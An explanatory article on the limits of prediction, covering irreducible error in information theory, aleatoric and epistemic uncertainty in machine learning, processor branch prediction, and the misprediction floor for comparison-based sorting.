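# Limits to prediction: when the information needed to know an outcome in advance is unavailable

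## What makes a prediction error irreducible

Limits to prediction are bounds on how well anyone can forecast an outcome from what they know at the time. Part of a forecast's error comes from the method, and a more skilled forecaster can reduce it using the same facts. The rest comes from facts the forecaster lacks, which skill can't make up for. A person guessing the tosses of a fair coin will be wrong about half the time in the long run, and so will a supercomputer, unless one of them can measure how the coin leaves the hand. This idea is usually formalized in information theory, the mathematical study of uncertainty and communication, which goes back to Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948).

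Knowing where the limit lies helps a forecaster decide whether to work on a better algorithm. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a forecaster whose accuracy is poor but already close to the limit has little to gain from one. If accuracy is far below the limit, improving the algorithm may help.

### The terms

The *information set* is everything the predictor may use when making a prediction, including measurements of the current case and the record of past cases from which it learned. The *irreducible error* is the lowest expected error that any method can reach with a given information set. The *reducible error* is a particular forecaster's expected error above that minimum, which a better method could remove without new information. *On the Limits of Prediction* (Catt, 2026) refers to a "declared" information set. The adjective is useful because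 how well a predictor could do is undefined until someone specifies what information it may use.

The simplest measure of error is the error rate, the share of guesses that turn out wrong. But many forecasts are probabilities, and the usual score for those in information theory is the *log loss*, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who gave it 50% loses 1 bit, one who gave it 25% loses 2 bits, and one who gave it one chance in a thousand loses about 10. The loss is zero if the forecaster gave it 100% and infinite if the forecaster gave it 0%.

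*Entropy* is the average uncertainty about an outcome, measured in bits. It equals the average log loss of a forecaster who states the true probabilities. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, a toss of a coin that lands heads 80% of the time has 0.72 bits, and an outcome that is certain has zero. *Conditional entropy* is the entropy of the outcome that remains once the predictor knows the information set, averaged over the possible contents of that set.

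### Why no method beats the limit

These terms fit together in one equation:

expected log loss = conditional entropy of the outcome + divergence between the true conditional probabilities and the forecast

To see where it comes from, fix what the predictor knows. Write p for the true probability of each possible outcome given that knowledge, meaning the frequency of the outcome among all cases that would look the same to the predictor. Write q for the probability that the forecaster states. The expected log loss is the sum of p × log(1/q) over the outcomes, and since 1/q equals 1/p times p/q, it splits in two:

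Σ p log(1/q) = Σ p log(1/p) + Σ p log(p/q)

The first sum on the right contains only the true probabilities. Averaged over everything the predictor might know, it is the conditional entropy. The second sum is the divergence (in full, the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and it is the only place where the forecast appears. It cannot be negative. For every positive number x, the natural logarithm ln x is at most x − 1, so

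Σ p ln(q/p) ≤ Σ p (q/p − 1) = Σ q − Σ p ≤ 0

because the true probabilities add up to 1 and the stated ones to no more than 1. Turning the fraction upside down flips the sign, so the divergence is zero or more, and it is zero only when the forecast matches the true probabilities exactly. (Logarithms to base 2 differ from natural ones by a constant factor, which changes nothing.)

The argument holds however the forecaster arrived at q, whether by a rule of thumb or with the largest neural network ever trained. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026) concludes from this that the most a forecaster can gain over a forecast made without the information is fixed "regardless of the complexity of the forecasting method or the computational resources deployed."

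These identities are standard, as Catt, an independent researcher, says in a recent paper that restates them and cites Shannon and the textbook by Cover and Thomas. He adds a method for using them, in which forecasters estimate how much information the data hold about the future at each distance ahead before choosing a model, and put modelling effort only where there is enough. He also concedes that forecasters will generally not reach the bound, because they don't know the true probabilities.

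### A worked example

Suppose a yes/no outcome is equally likely to go either way, and the predictor sees only one signal, which is correct 80% of the time. The best guess follows the signal and is wrong 20% of the time. The best probability forecast gives 80% to the outcome the signal indicates, and its expected log loss is 0.72 bits. Without the signal, the best forecast would have an expected loss of 1 bit, so the signal removes 0.28 bits and the predictor cannot remove the other 0.72.

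A forecaster who trusts the same signal too much and always says 95% has an expected loss of 0.92 bits. Of that, 0.20 bits is reducible, because she could remove it by lowering her stated probability to 80%. A forecaster who always says 99% has an expected loss of 1.34 bits and would do better to ignore the signal and say 50%. These forecasters all guess the same side every time, so they have the same error rate of 20%.

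Adding a second signal that is also right 80% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent of the first one's, leaves the error rate at 20%. The two signals agree in 68% of cases (both right in 64%, both wrong in 4%), and when they agree they are right 94% of the time. In the other 32% they contradict each other, and the predictor has only an even chance of guessing correctly. The error rate is therefore 4% plus half of 32%, or 20%. But the second signal shows which guesses are more reliable, so the entropy falls to 0.54 bits. A predictor free to decline the cases where the signals disagree would be wrong on only 6% of the rest.

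Adding a third signal guarantees a majority, which is wrong only when at least two of the signals are wrong. This happens in 10.4% of cases.

| Independent signals, each right 80% of the time | Error rate of the best guess | Entropy that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1 bit |
| One | 20% | 0.72 bits |
| Two | 20% | 0.54 bits |
| Three | 10.4% | 0.41 bits |

The values in the entropy column fall at every step. They could not have risen, because Shannon showed that extra knowledge never increases uncertainty. TU Berlin's *Joint Entropy and Conditional Entropy* specifies that this holds on average. A second signal that contradicts the first raises the predictor's uncertainty from 0.72 bits back to a full bit. This happens about a third of the time, but the drop in uncertainty when the signals agree more than offsets it.

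Shannon also considered an observer who can see the truth and sends corrections to someone who has only the noisy signal. Over a long run of cases, the corrections must carry at least the leftover (conditional) entropy per case, which Shannon called "missing information". That amount is enough to remove all but an arbitrarily small share of the mistakes. For the single 80% signal, it is 0.72 bits per outcome. In Shannon's own example, one digit in a hundred arrives wrong, and the corrections need 0.081 bits per digit. This is more than 0.01 because the receiver must also learn *which* digits are wrong.

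### Irreducible with this information

With one or two signals, the predictor could not get its error rate below 20%. A third signal cut that rate by nearly half, although nothing about the outcome had changed. An error is irreducible only relative to the information the predictor has, so a claim that an error is irreducible is incomplete unless it states that information.

Catt describes the two remedies, better models and richer information, as "fundamentally different interventions" and gives a schematic example of a monthly series with a yearly pattern. The series' own history helps predict it one to four months ahead and again at eleven to thirteen months, when the yearly pattern repeats, but hardly at all in between. No refinement of the model would change that, but an outside indicator correlated with the series' values six to eight months later would make useful forecasts possible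 at that range.

Often the information needed for a prediction exists but would take too many resources to obtain. *Irreducible Detail*, an Overcoming Bias blog post about fields whose own theories imply limits on prediction, makes this point about thermodynamics, where learning the exact state of a system unavoidably takes a lot of resources. It makes a similar case for finance, where knowing the future returns of particular assets would be so valuable that few people can have a cheap way of knowing them.

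### Missing information, hard computation and poor method

An overconfident forecaster, like the one who says 95%, has a poor method that she can fix with the information she already has. A forecaster who says 80% and is wrong one time in five needs more information to do better. Forecasters can also fall short because of a *computation limit*, where the answer follows from known facts but nobody can work it out in time, or at all. This is easy to confuse with missing information because it feels the same to the forecaster.

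The digits of pi, an example Shannon used, are a mild case of unavailable information. A machine that calculates them involves no chance, so its entropy is zero. But if building a second machine to calculate them again is impractical, an engineer may choose to treat them as random.

Cryptography provides a sharper case, the pseudorandom generator, which is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that looks random. Suppose the seed is 256 bits and the output is a million binary digits. Only the seed is random, so the output's total entropy is at most 256 bits, an average of less than 0.0003 bits per digit given the earlier digits. A predictor with unlimited computing power that knew the program could watch the first stretch of output, try every possible seed, and then predict almost every later digit. A predictor with realistic computing power could predict those digits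 little better than by guessing. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) makes this exact with "time-bounded entropy", the unpredictability that remains for the best model that must run within a given time. It proves that for any observer restricted to polynomial time (running time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size), the output of such a generator has nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy, close to one bit per digit. The theorem describes what happens as the seed gets longer, so the figures of 256 and a million are only illustrations. It also assumes that such generators exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.

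Simple checks do not reveal the pattern either. *Algorithmic Information Theory and Foundations of Probability* (2009) notes that an ordinary file-compression program would rarely shorten such a string.

The equation above puts computation limits in the divergence term, the formally reducible part, because a better method exists mathematically, even though nobody can run it. So a large divergence term does not by itself show that the forecaster was careless, and calling the error "reducible" may mislead anyone deciding where to spend effort. More information and more computation can also substitute for each other. For example, a predictor given the 256-bit seed no longer needs an infeasible calculation, because running the generator forwards is fast.

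### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

The machine learning literature mostly calls chance in the thing being predicted *aleatoric* uncertainty and the forecaster's ignorance *epistemic* uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may put both at 50–50, but could look the word up in a dictionary, whereas no such reference gives the result of the toss in advance. Many authors therefore treat "epistemic" as a synonym for reducible and "aleatoric" as a synonym for irreducible. *Probabilistic Scores of Classifiers, Calibration is not Enough* (2024) applies similar terms to a split like the one above, using "epistemic loss" for the distance between the forecast and the true probabilities and "irreducible loss"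 for the remainder.

Whether an error is irreducible can depend on what the learner is able to measure. A coin toss, for example, is aleatoric only for someone who cannot measure the throw. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe two classes of objects that overlap when a learner measures one feature of them. In the overlap even a perfect learner can only give odds, so the uncertainty there counts as aleatoric. Measuring a second feature may separate the classes completely, which would be impossible if the uncertainty were in the objects themselves. They conclude that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are not "absolute notions" and depend on how one sets up the problem. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on estimating both kinds, also acknowledges that measuring additional features can reduce the aleatoric part.

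Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, argues that more of the same data cannot always reduce epistemic uncertainty. In the paper's example, a hidden yes/no fact is equally likely either way, and cases can come from two regions. In region A, the labels are coin tosses unrelated to the hidden fact, while in region B every label equals it. The predictor has seen only cases from A and must predict a label in B. However many more cases from A it sees, it still has one full bit of uncertainty, which a single case from B would remove. This uncertainty is epistemic because anyone who knew the hidden fact would know the label. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data can remove and a part that only data from elsewhere can.

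Young acknowledges that the conceptual point is older, but claims to have proved it. It matters in practice because engineers often estimate epistemic uncertainty by training several networks and measuring how far they disagree. Young tried this on a noisier version of the example, in which the labels in B match the hidden fact 90% of the time. The true epistemic uncertainty was 0.53 bits throughout, but disagreement among eight small networks fell from about 0.33 bits to 0.0005 during training. Young attributes this to successful training, which leads every network to the same hedged forecast, the right one for the data they have seen. Agreement among good methods may mean that they have all reached the limit for their shared information, but it is not evidence of how well they could predict with different information.

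In terms of information sets, whether a prediction error is irreducible depends mostly on whether the predictor could get the fact it lacks before it has to answer.

### What a forecaster at the limit can still do

A prediction error is irreducible when no method using the available information can have a lower expected error over many cases. A single forecast may still be correct. The outcome also doesn't have to be random. The label in region B was fully determined, and for a forecaster's purposes most of the weather is too, but small measurement errors grow until they make the forecast unreliable.

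A forecaster at the limit can also be *calibrated*, which means that her 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time, and so on for every probability. The forecaster who says 80% based on a single signal is calibrated because he is wrong one time in five, the error rate he gave in advance. If he bet on his forecasts at even stakes, he would gain an average of 60 cents for every dollar he bet.

A calibrated forecaster can still ignore useful information, however. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives the example of a population split into two equal groups, where an event happens to 90% of people in one group and 10% in the other. A forecaster who predicts 50% for everybody is perfectly calibrated. His average log loss is 1 bit, but he could reduce it to 0.47 bits by predicting 90% for the first group and 10% for the second. Adjusting his probabilities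 to match past frequencies would not help, because they already match.

Passing calibration checks also doesn't show that the remaining error is irreducible. Young observes that a predictor that has reached the limit for its information passes all of them, even when one observation from elsewhere would settle the question. Finding the limit takes other evidence, such as knowledge of how the outcome comes about or a comparison of many methods on the same data. Researchers dispute whether a limit measured by comparing methods can ever count as final.

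## A processor guessing which way a program will branch

Programs are full of *branches*, points where the next instruction depends on a condition, such as whether a number is above zero. A processor usually reaches a branch before it has evaluated the condition, so it predicts the result and carries on. It makes hundreds of millions of these predictions a second and checks each one almost immediately. On most programs, well over 90% are right. For many of the wrong ones, the information needed was already in the machine but reached the predictor a few nanoseconds too late.

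### Why a processor has to guess

A processor handles instructions on something like an assembly line, called a pipeline. It fetches an instruction, decodes it, collects the values it needs, carries it out and records the result. Each step takes at least one cycle, or tick of the processor's clock. To keep the line busy, the processor fetches new instructions every cycle, long before it has finished the earlier ones. At a branch, it has to fetch another instruction in the next cycle, but it won't evaluate the branch's condition until the branch has moved down the line, perhaps 20 cycles later. If the condition depends on a value that is still on its way from memory, the delay is longer.

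The processor could simply wait. Suppose that one instruction in five is a branch and each wait takes 20 cycles. Waiting would then add an average of 4 cycles to every instruction, although a fast processor can otherwise finish several instructions per cycle. So the processor picks a direction and starts on the instructions it finds there. If the guess was right, it has lost nothing. If the guess was wrong, which engineers call a *misprediction*, it discards everything it has done since the branch and starts again on the other side. Algorithmica's *The Cost of Branching* puts the time needed to refill the pipeline at 15 to 20 cycles. If 5% of guesses are wrong and each costs 20 cycles, the average cost is

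1/5 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.2 extra cycles per instruction

This delay is a twentieth of the delay from waiting, but it is still large. Without it, a processor that finishes four instructions per cycle would average 0.25 cycles per instruction, so an extra 0.2 cycles per instruction makes the program take 80% longer.

Mispredictions waste more work now that processors handle more instructions at once. *RUNLTS* (Koizumi, Maekawa and colleagues, 2025) compares the most powerful processors of 2016, which fetched four instructions per cycle and kept about 200 in progress, with current ones, which fetch ten and keep more than 500 in progress. A processor now often discards over a hundred instructions after a single wrong guess.

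Measured losses can also exceed 20 cycles per error. Man, Gou and colleagues (2025), in *LVCP*, used 105 recorded programs from the 2025 branch prediction championship, a contest in which researchers test their predictors on the same recordings. The programs had about 132 branches per thousand instructions, and a strong standard predictor got 3.4 of them wrong, or 2.6%. The simulated processor spent about 146 cycles per thousand instructions on the wrong path, or about 42 cycles per error.

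### How TAGE uses the past

The simplest predictors keep a small counter for each branch. The counter goes up when the program takes the branch (jumps elsewhere) and down when it doesn't, and the predictor uses the counter's sign to make its next guess. According to the blog Made of Bugs, this works because most branches strongly favour one direction, and a counter with a few levels can keep the same guess after an occasional exception.

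A counter ignores context, though. In a loop that runs five times and has no other branches inside it, the branch at the end goes back to the start four times and then exits. The counter always guesses "back", so it is wrong one time in five. A predictor that uses the last three outcomes does no better, because three "backs" in a row come before both the fourth "back" and the exit. A predictor that uses the last four outcomes makes no mistakes once it has learned the pattern, because four "backs" in a row are always followed by the exit. Adding the fourth past outcome to the information set reduces the conditional entropy to zero.

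Longer histories have a price. They separate situations that shorter ones lump together, but any particular long history takes longer to come round again, and storing many of them takes up space. TAGE, a design that Seznec and Michaud published in 2006, handles this by keeping several tables, each for a different length of history:

1. For each table, the predictor combines the address of the branch with a record of the most recent branches in the program. The length of the record grows by a roughly constant factor from one table to the next, for example 5, 10, 20 and 40 branches.
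2. It looks in every table for an entry that matches this combination.
3. The match with the longest history supplies the guess. If no table has a match, a plain table of counters supplies it.
4. If the guess turns out wrong, the predictor creates an entry in a table with a longer history, so that it can tell the two situations apart next time.

Most of the storage goes to tables for short histories, where useful patterns are common, while tables for long histories capture the occasional link between distant branches. Later versions added a component for loops and a "statistical corrector", which overrides TAGE on branches that TAGE tends to get wrong. This version, TAGE-SC-L, won the 2016 championship. Man and colleagues note that TAGE-based predictors have won every championship since the design first appeared.

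### Branches that depend on fresh data

A history-based predictor uses the address of the branch, the directions of earlier branches and what it has recorded from similar cases. These are enough when the outcome repeats a pattern or follows from an earlier branch. When the program tests a value it has just loaded from memory, the history may contain little information about the result.

*Branch Runahead* (Pruett and Patt, 2021) gives an example from leela, a Go-playing program that engineers use to test processors. For a given point on the board, leela checks whether each of eight neighbouring positions is empty. The board's contents are in memory, but leela checks a different part of the board each time, and the results of earlier branches don't show whether those positions are empty. The branch that depends on this check is one of the most frequently mispredicted in the program.

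Lin and Tarsa (2019), in *Branch Prediction Is Not A Solved Problem*, measured what share of mispredictions comes from hard branches like this one. They tested an 8 KB version of TAGE-SC-L on nine programs from SPEC 2017, a standard collection for measuring processor speed, and it predicted 95.2% of branches correctly on average. They divided each run into stretches of 30 million instructions and picked out the branches that ran at least 15,000 times in a stretch, caused at least 1,000 mispredictions and were predicted with less than 99% accuracy. On average, ten of the roughly one thousand branches in a stretch met these conditions, and they caused 55.3% of the mispredictions.

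Correcting all the mispredictions would have raised the number of instructions per cycle by 18.5%. Increasing the predictor's storage eightfold, to 64 KB, raised it by only 2.7%, even assuming that the larger tables took no longer to read. The hard branches used up table space with little benefit. The predictor allocated a table entry to a typical hard branch 13,093 times, compared with four times for an ordinary branch, because the hard branch's history kept changing and old entries were rarely useful again.

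Lin and Tarsa also looked for useful information in the branch histories. For the busiest hard branch in each program, they traced the earlier branches that had tested some of the same data. These all fell within the last 3,000 branches, the limit of the 64 KB predictor's history. But their positions varied and irrelevant branches surrounded them, so a predictor that relies on exact repeats could make little use of them. At least some of the error on the hard branches might therefore come from a poor prediction method.

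A second problem in large applications was that many branches ran too rarely to learn from. In a sample that included a game and two databases, 85% of branches ran fewer than 100 times during 30 million instructions. The predictor starts with empty tables whenever a program starts, so it has few past cases of such a branch to learn from. The missing information is a longer record, which earlier runs of the same program could have provided.

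### Using values as well as history

By the 2025 championship, entrants had 192 KB of storage, and several used it for more than branch history. *CBP2025 Closing Remarks, Results, and Awards* (Sheikh, 2025) lists RUNLTS first of nine entries, an updated TAGE from the chip company SiFive second and LVCP third. Both RUNLTS and LVCP gave the predictor access to values the program was working with.

RUNLTS uses the contents of registers, the storage slots that hold the values a processor is currently using. It reduces each 64-bit value to a 12-bit summary and learns which summaries tend to go with which outcomes. It made 3.197 mispredictions per thousand instructions, about 6% fewer than the 3.408 made by a version of TAGE-SC-L of the same size that Koizumi and colleagues tuned themselves. The reduction came from several changes, of which using register values gave the largest and broadest improvement.

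The gain was modest partly because the most relevant values are usually the newest, which are unavailable to the predictor. When the processor guesses, it generally hasn't finished the last hundred or so instructions before the branch. Koizumi and colleagues found that register values help most just after a misprediction. While the processor was following the wrong path, many of the instructions still in progress had time to finish, so more values are available when it restarts.

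LVCP uses values loaded from memory. It suits loops that run a varying number of times. A history-based predictor has trouble guessing when such a loop will end, but the program may have loaded the number of repetitions just before the loop began. The whole entry made 2.07% fewer mispredictions than a standard TAGE-SC-L. Man and colleagues also found that more than 20% of the mispredicted branches correlated well with a particular value loaded earlier, but that the value arrived too late for the guess. This is a rough measure of how much of the error comes from information that exists in the machine but arrives too late to be used.

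A predictor that uses more information needs time and energy to process it. The 2025 contest did not directly score either. The 2026 contest, described in IEEE TCCA's *Next-Generation Championship in Branch Prediction (CBP-NG)* (2026), was the first to score energy use and prediction delay along with accuracy.

### Timing as a clue

In *The Non-Predictability of Mispredicted Branches using Timing Information*, Constantinou, Perais and Sazeides (2026) tried a less obvious kind of information, the time the processor takes to resolve a branch, or find out which way it goes. Unlike branch history, this timing depends on the hardware as well as the program. For example, a branch resolves quickly if its data is in the cache (a small, fast memory for recently used data) and slowly if the data has to come from farther away. A single delay can therefore reflect many different events inside the processor.

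They first ruled out a lack of storage as the cause of the errors by simulating a TAGE predictor whose tables had 32 million entries, far too many for a real processor. It still made 19.9 mispredictions per thousand instructions on the SPEC program mcf, and 8.7 on leela. One sorting routine in mcf contained six hard branches, with misprediction rates from 11.1% to 31.3%. There is a proof that efficient sorting needs unpredictable comparisons, but the branch that Constantinou and colleagues examined most closely does not compare two elements of the list.

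This branch checks whether the part of the list that the routine is currently sorting has more than 40 elements. The routine sorts by repeatedly splitting the list in two, and it chooses the splitting point more carefully when a part is large. Only about 18% of the parts it checks have more than 40 elements, and the predictor misses nearly all of them, which gives it an error rate of 18.6%.

After splitting a large part, the routine typically tests at least seven small parts before it returns to the large one. The predictor fails here because each of those tests trains it to predict another no.

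Timing helps because the processor slows down when the routine comes back. While sorting the small parts, the routine used so much other data that the large part's variables may have dropped out of the fastest cache. If so, the processor must fetch them again, which delays the branches that test them. One of these branches comes shortly before the size test. When that branch sent the program back for another pass and took more than 20 cycles to resolve, the predictor got the size test wrong 82% of the time, compared with 15% when the branch resolved faster.

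Most of this timing information is not available when the processor makes its first guess. Constantinou and colleagues therefore simulated a second predictor that predicted the branch again some cycles later, using a string of bits that recorded whether each neighbouring branch had been fast or slow. If the second prediction differed from the first guess and had high confidence, the processor switched to the other side of the branch. Switching correctly saves the rest of the wait, but switching away from a correct guess forces the processor to refill the whole pipeline.

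They tested this on 92 hard branches from ten programs, trying many settings and keeping the best ones for each branch. Even with this advantage, timing did not improve overall performance over the huge TAGE predictor. It clearly helped on two branches, both in the sorting routine. With the second look after four cycles, timing removed 33% of the mispredictions on the size test, and the next best reduction for any branch was 12%.

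For most of the others, the delay had little to do with the outcome. In omnetpp, a network simulator, one hard branch compares the priorities of two messages that have the same timestamp. The time the processor takes to load the priorities does not indicate which is higher. Constantinou and colleagues grouped the executions of this branch by timing pattern and found that no pattern made the outcome easier to predict than it already was with TAGE. Many other hard branches resolved too quickly for timing to be useful. On average, the processor discovered 60% of the mispredictions within 20 cycles of the branch joining the queue of instructions in progress.

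These results show that extra information may barely lower the conditional entropy. They apply to a TAGE-style predictor using timing information that marked each branch only as fast or slow. Constantinou and colleagues suggest that separating the causes of delay might work better, and they leave open whether other kinds of hardware information would help.

### Working out the answer early

In the Go program, the processor could find out whether the next position is empty by looking at the board, but it normally does so after it has made the guess. *Precomputation* takes the few instructions that decide the branch and runs them ahead of the rest of the program, so the answer is ready in time.

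Researchers had tried this before, often by having a second processor core run a shortened copy of the program. Pruett and Patt designed a cheaper version that works out what to run while the program is running:

1. The processor keeps track of which branches it often mispredicts.
2. For each of these, it works backwards through recent instructions to find the ones that produced the tested value. It usually needs fewer than eight simple operations, which together form a "dependence chain".
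3. A small separate unit runs the chain repeatedly, getting ahead of the main program, and puts the results in a queue.
4. When the processor reaches the branch, it takes the next result from the queue and ignores TAGE's guess.

For the Go branch, the chain moves to the next neighbouring position, loads its contents and compares them with the code for "empty". The unit runs as if the loop will continue, so its results are useless after the eighth neighbour. When the processor detects a misprediction, it copies its current register values to the unit, which restarts from them. The design also has to handle branches that affect each other. In leela, a second hard branch runs only if the position is empty, so its chain has to wait for the first branch's result.

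Pruett and Patt tested three versions on programs with more than two mispredictions per thousand instructions. They compared each with a 64 KB TAGE-SC-L and also tried enlarging TAGE by 16 KB.

| Added to a 64 KB TAGE-SC-L | Reduction in mispredictions per thousand instructions | Increase in instructions per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 16 KB of extra TAGE storage | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Precomputation, 9 KB | 37.5% | 8.2% |
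| Precomputation, 17 KB | 43.6% | 13.7% |
| Precomputation, unlimited storage | 47.5% | 16.9% |

Their main figures, 47.5% and 16.9%, are for the version with unlimited storage. The 17 KB version gets most of the benefit, but uses only about as much storage as the TAGE enlargement that brought almost no improvement. Pruett and Patt chose programs with many mispredictions, so the average program would probably gain less.

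A precomputed prediction also has to arrive before the processor needs it, and the unit produced only about 40% of its predictions on time. Nearly all the results that the processor used were correct. The late ones generally came from chains with too many slow operations. A chain can't start until its own inputs are known, so if the program produces those inputs just before the branch, the chain has little time to get ahead of the program. The processor also carried out 34.3% more basic operations than before, although its total energy use fell on average because the programs finished sooner.

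Later designs have continued to work on this timing problem, including a 2024 precomputation design by Deshmukh, Cai and Patt that Man and colleagues cite. Man and colleagues also suggest a fallback for values that arrive too late for the first guess. A real processor could correct its guess as soon as the value arrives, even before the branch executes, and so spend less time on the wrong path. This would not have improved their score in the 2025 championship because the rules allowed only one prediction per branch.

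### Impossible from history

The subtitle of *Branch Runahead* describes the branches it targets as "impossible to predict", while its abstract says they "fundamentally cannot be predicted via a history based approach". The abstract is more accurate because it limits the claim to predictions made from history. For the 32 hardest branches in each program, Pruett and Patt found an average misprediction rate of 11% with the 64 KB TAGE-SC-L predictor and 9% with a TAGE predictor that had unlimited storage. Using dependence chains reduced the rate on the same branches to 5%.

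A branch in the Go program is a case of missing information for the predictor, but of a computation limit for the processor as a whole. The predictor has no access to the board. The processor has both the program and the board in memory, and these determine the outcome, but it normally can't work the outcome out before it has to guess. Precomputation turns the data in memory into information the predictor can use. The processor could also eliminate the error by waiting, which would add about 4 cycles per instruction in the example above.

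It is harder to say how much of the 9% a predictor with only history could never eliminate. Unlimited storage removes one weakness of TAGE, but the predictor still learns by matching patterns, which Lin and Tarsa had found wasteful on hard branches. In 2020 Zangeneh, Pruett, Patt and colleagues presented BranchNet, which uses a neural network for the hard branches and TAGE-SC-L for the rest. The network learns in advance from recordings of the program and can pick out a few relevant branches in a long, noisy history even when their positions change. According to Constantinou and colleagues, BranchNet made 7.6% fewer mispredictions than unlimited TAGE on the SPEC 2017 programs, and 15.7% fewer in the best case.

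BranchNet, like TAGE, guesses from branch history, so some of the error that remained when TAGE had unlimited storage was probably due to TAGE's method. However, BranchNet had also learned from earlier runs, while TAGE started each run with nothing, so BranchNet had more information. Either way, a predictor using history could reach a lower error rate than TAGE did with unlimited storage.

A better network would still need the branch history to contain information about the outcome. Pruett and Patt point out that BranchNet is less effective for branches that depend on fresh data, because it needs a correlation between the outcome and earlier branches. If nothing in the Go program's history reveals whether the next position is empty, even the most powerful network could only estimate the odds.

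## Sorting a list: why efficient comparisons cannot be predicted

It is rarely possible to prove how many mispredictions a better branch predictor could avoid. Sorting a randomly ordered list is an exception, because the task fixes how much uncertainty the comparisons must resolve. If a program sorts with close to the fewest possible comparisons, nearly every comparison must be about equally likely to go either way, so a processor that predicts the results is wrong about half the time. The program can lower that rate by making more comparisons, or remove the need for prediction by acting on the results without branches.

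### How much a sort has to find out

Suppose a program can learn about the items in a list only by comparing two at a time, no two items are equal, and every order is equally likely. A list of n items has n! possible orders (n! is 1 × 2 × ... × n), so the entropy of the order is log2(n!) bits. The program has to identify the order, since different orders need different rearrangements. Each comparison has two possible results and yields at most one bit, so the program needs at least log2(n!) comparisons on average. *Self-Improving Algorithms* (2009) justifies this by treating the results as a coded message. Anyone with the program and the results can work out the order, and no code can be shorter on average than the entropy of what it conveys.

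For long lists, log2(n!) is roughly n log2 n − 1.44n. A thousand items take about 8,530 bits.

Three items have six possible orders, so identifying the right one takes 2.58 bits. A comparison gives at most one bit, so a program sometimes needs three comparisons. *Sorting as Gradient Flow on the Permutohedron* (2025) illustrates this with a tree of the possible results. Suppose the items are A, B and C, and all six orders are equally likely. The first comparison, A with B, is a coin toss. If A is smaller, C is equally likely to belong before A, between A and B, or after B. The program then compares B with C, and C is smaller two times in three. When it is, the program must also compare A with C, which is another coin toss. Sorting the items this way takes 2.67 comparisons on average, and the best possible predictor gets an average of 1/2 + 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1.17 of them wrong.

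### The fewest possible mispredictions

The same reasoning gives a floor for any sort that branches on every comparison. Write e for the probability of a comparison's rarer result, given all the earlier results. The best guess is the commoner result, so e is also the chance of a misprediction. The comparison yields

h(e) = e log2(1/e) + (1 − e) log2(1/(1 − e)) bits

This function, called the binary entropy, rises from 0 when e is 0 to one bit when e is 1/2. The floor follows in three steps:

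1. The comparisons together reveal the order and nothing else, so the bits they yield add up to log2(n!) on average.
2. If the program makes C comparisons on average, each yields an average of log2(n!)/C bits.
3. For a given average yield, the error rate is lowest when every comparison yields the same amount.

So the expected number of mispredictions is at least C × e*, where e* is the error probability (at most 1/2) for which h(e*) = log2(n!)/C.

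The third step relies on the curve of error probability against yield being convex, which means that the average error probability is never below the error probability at the average yield. For example, if two comparisons yield one bit in total because one is a coin toss and the other is certain, the predictor expects 0.5 errors. If each yields half a bit instead, each has an error probability of 11%, and the predictor expects 0.22 errors. With three items, the comparisons yield 0.97 bits each on average, so the predictor must expect at least 1.06 errors. The actual figure is 1.17, which is higher because the yields are unequal.

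If C is as small as possible, each comparison yields a full bit and e* is 1/2. For a thousand items, that means about 4,260 mispredictions. Insertion sort has far fewer. It takes each item in turn and moves it back past larger items until it meets a smaller one, so a predictor that always guesses "keep going" is wrong about once per item, or about 1,000 times. But insertion sort makes about 250,000 comparisons, 29 times the minimum. The lower bound for that many comparisons is about 890 mispredictions, close to insertion sort's total. Biggar and Gregg (2005), in *Sorting in the Presence of Branch Prediction and Caches*, found that insertion sort caused the fewest mispredictions of the comparison-based methods they studied.

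Extra comparisons lower the floor on mispredictions, but with diminishing returns. For a long list, doubling the minimum number of comparisons lowers the floor from 0.50 to 0.22 times n log2 n, but with sixteen times the minimum it is still 0.12 times n log2 n. Brodal and Moruz proved a bound of this kind in 2005. *BlockQuicksort* (Edelkamp and Weiß, 2016) states that, ignoring constant factors, a sort that makes d × n log n comparisons has at least n log n / log d mispredictions. The theorem applies only if every comparison is followed by a conditional branch that depends on its result.

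The floor above also assumes that the predictor knows only the program and the results of earlier comparisons in the same run. A predictor could do better if it had watched the program sort the same list before, or if it read the two items before the program compared them, as precomputation does.

### Quicksort and the choice of pivot

Quicksort, one of the most widely used sorting methods, lets the programmer choose a point on this trade-off. It picks one item as the *pivot*, compares every other item with it, moves smaller items to the left and larger ones to the right, and then sorts each side the same way.

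If the pivot is the median, an item is equally likely to fall on either side of it, so every comparison yields one bit and the predictor can do no better than chance. If the pivot is always at the tenth percentile, 90% of items are larger and the predictor is wrong only 10% of the time. But each comparison then yields 0.47 bits, so the program needs 1/0.47 = 2.13 times as many comparisons as with the median. A pivot picked at random is between these cases on average, with a quarter of the items on the side with fewer items.

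The table gives the results in units of n log2 n. It leaves out terms that matter less as lists get longer, and it assumes that the predictor can always identify which side of the pivot is more common.

| Pivot | Comparisons | Mispredictions | Floor for that many comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Median of three random items | 1.19 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Random item | 1.39 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
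| Tenth percentile | 2.13 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Pivots at the median and at the tenth percentile both reach the lower bound, because every comparison with a pivot at a fixed percentile yields the same amount of information. When pivots are chosen at random, their percentiles vary, so some comparisons yield more information than others.

A more sophisticated predictor would not improve on these numbers. *Analysis of Branch Misses in Quicksort* (Martínez, Nebel and Wild, 2014) shows that once the pivot is fixed, the comparison results are independent of each other. The history therefore contains no pattern, and a predictor can learn from it only which result is more common. Biggar and Gregg found that advanced predictors, which match patterns in the history, usually did worse on sorting than simple ones, probably because they learn more slowly.

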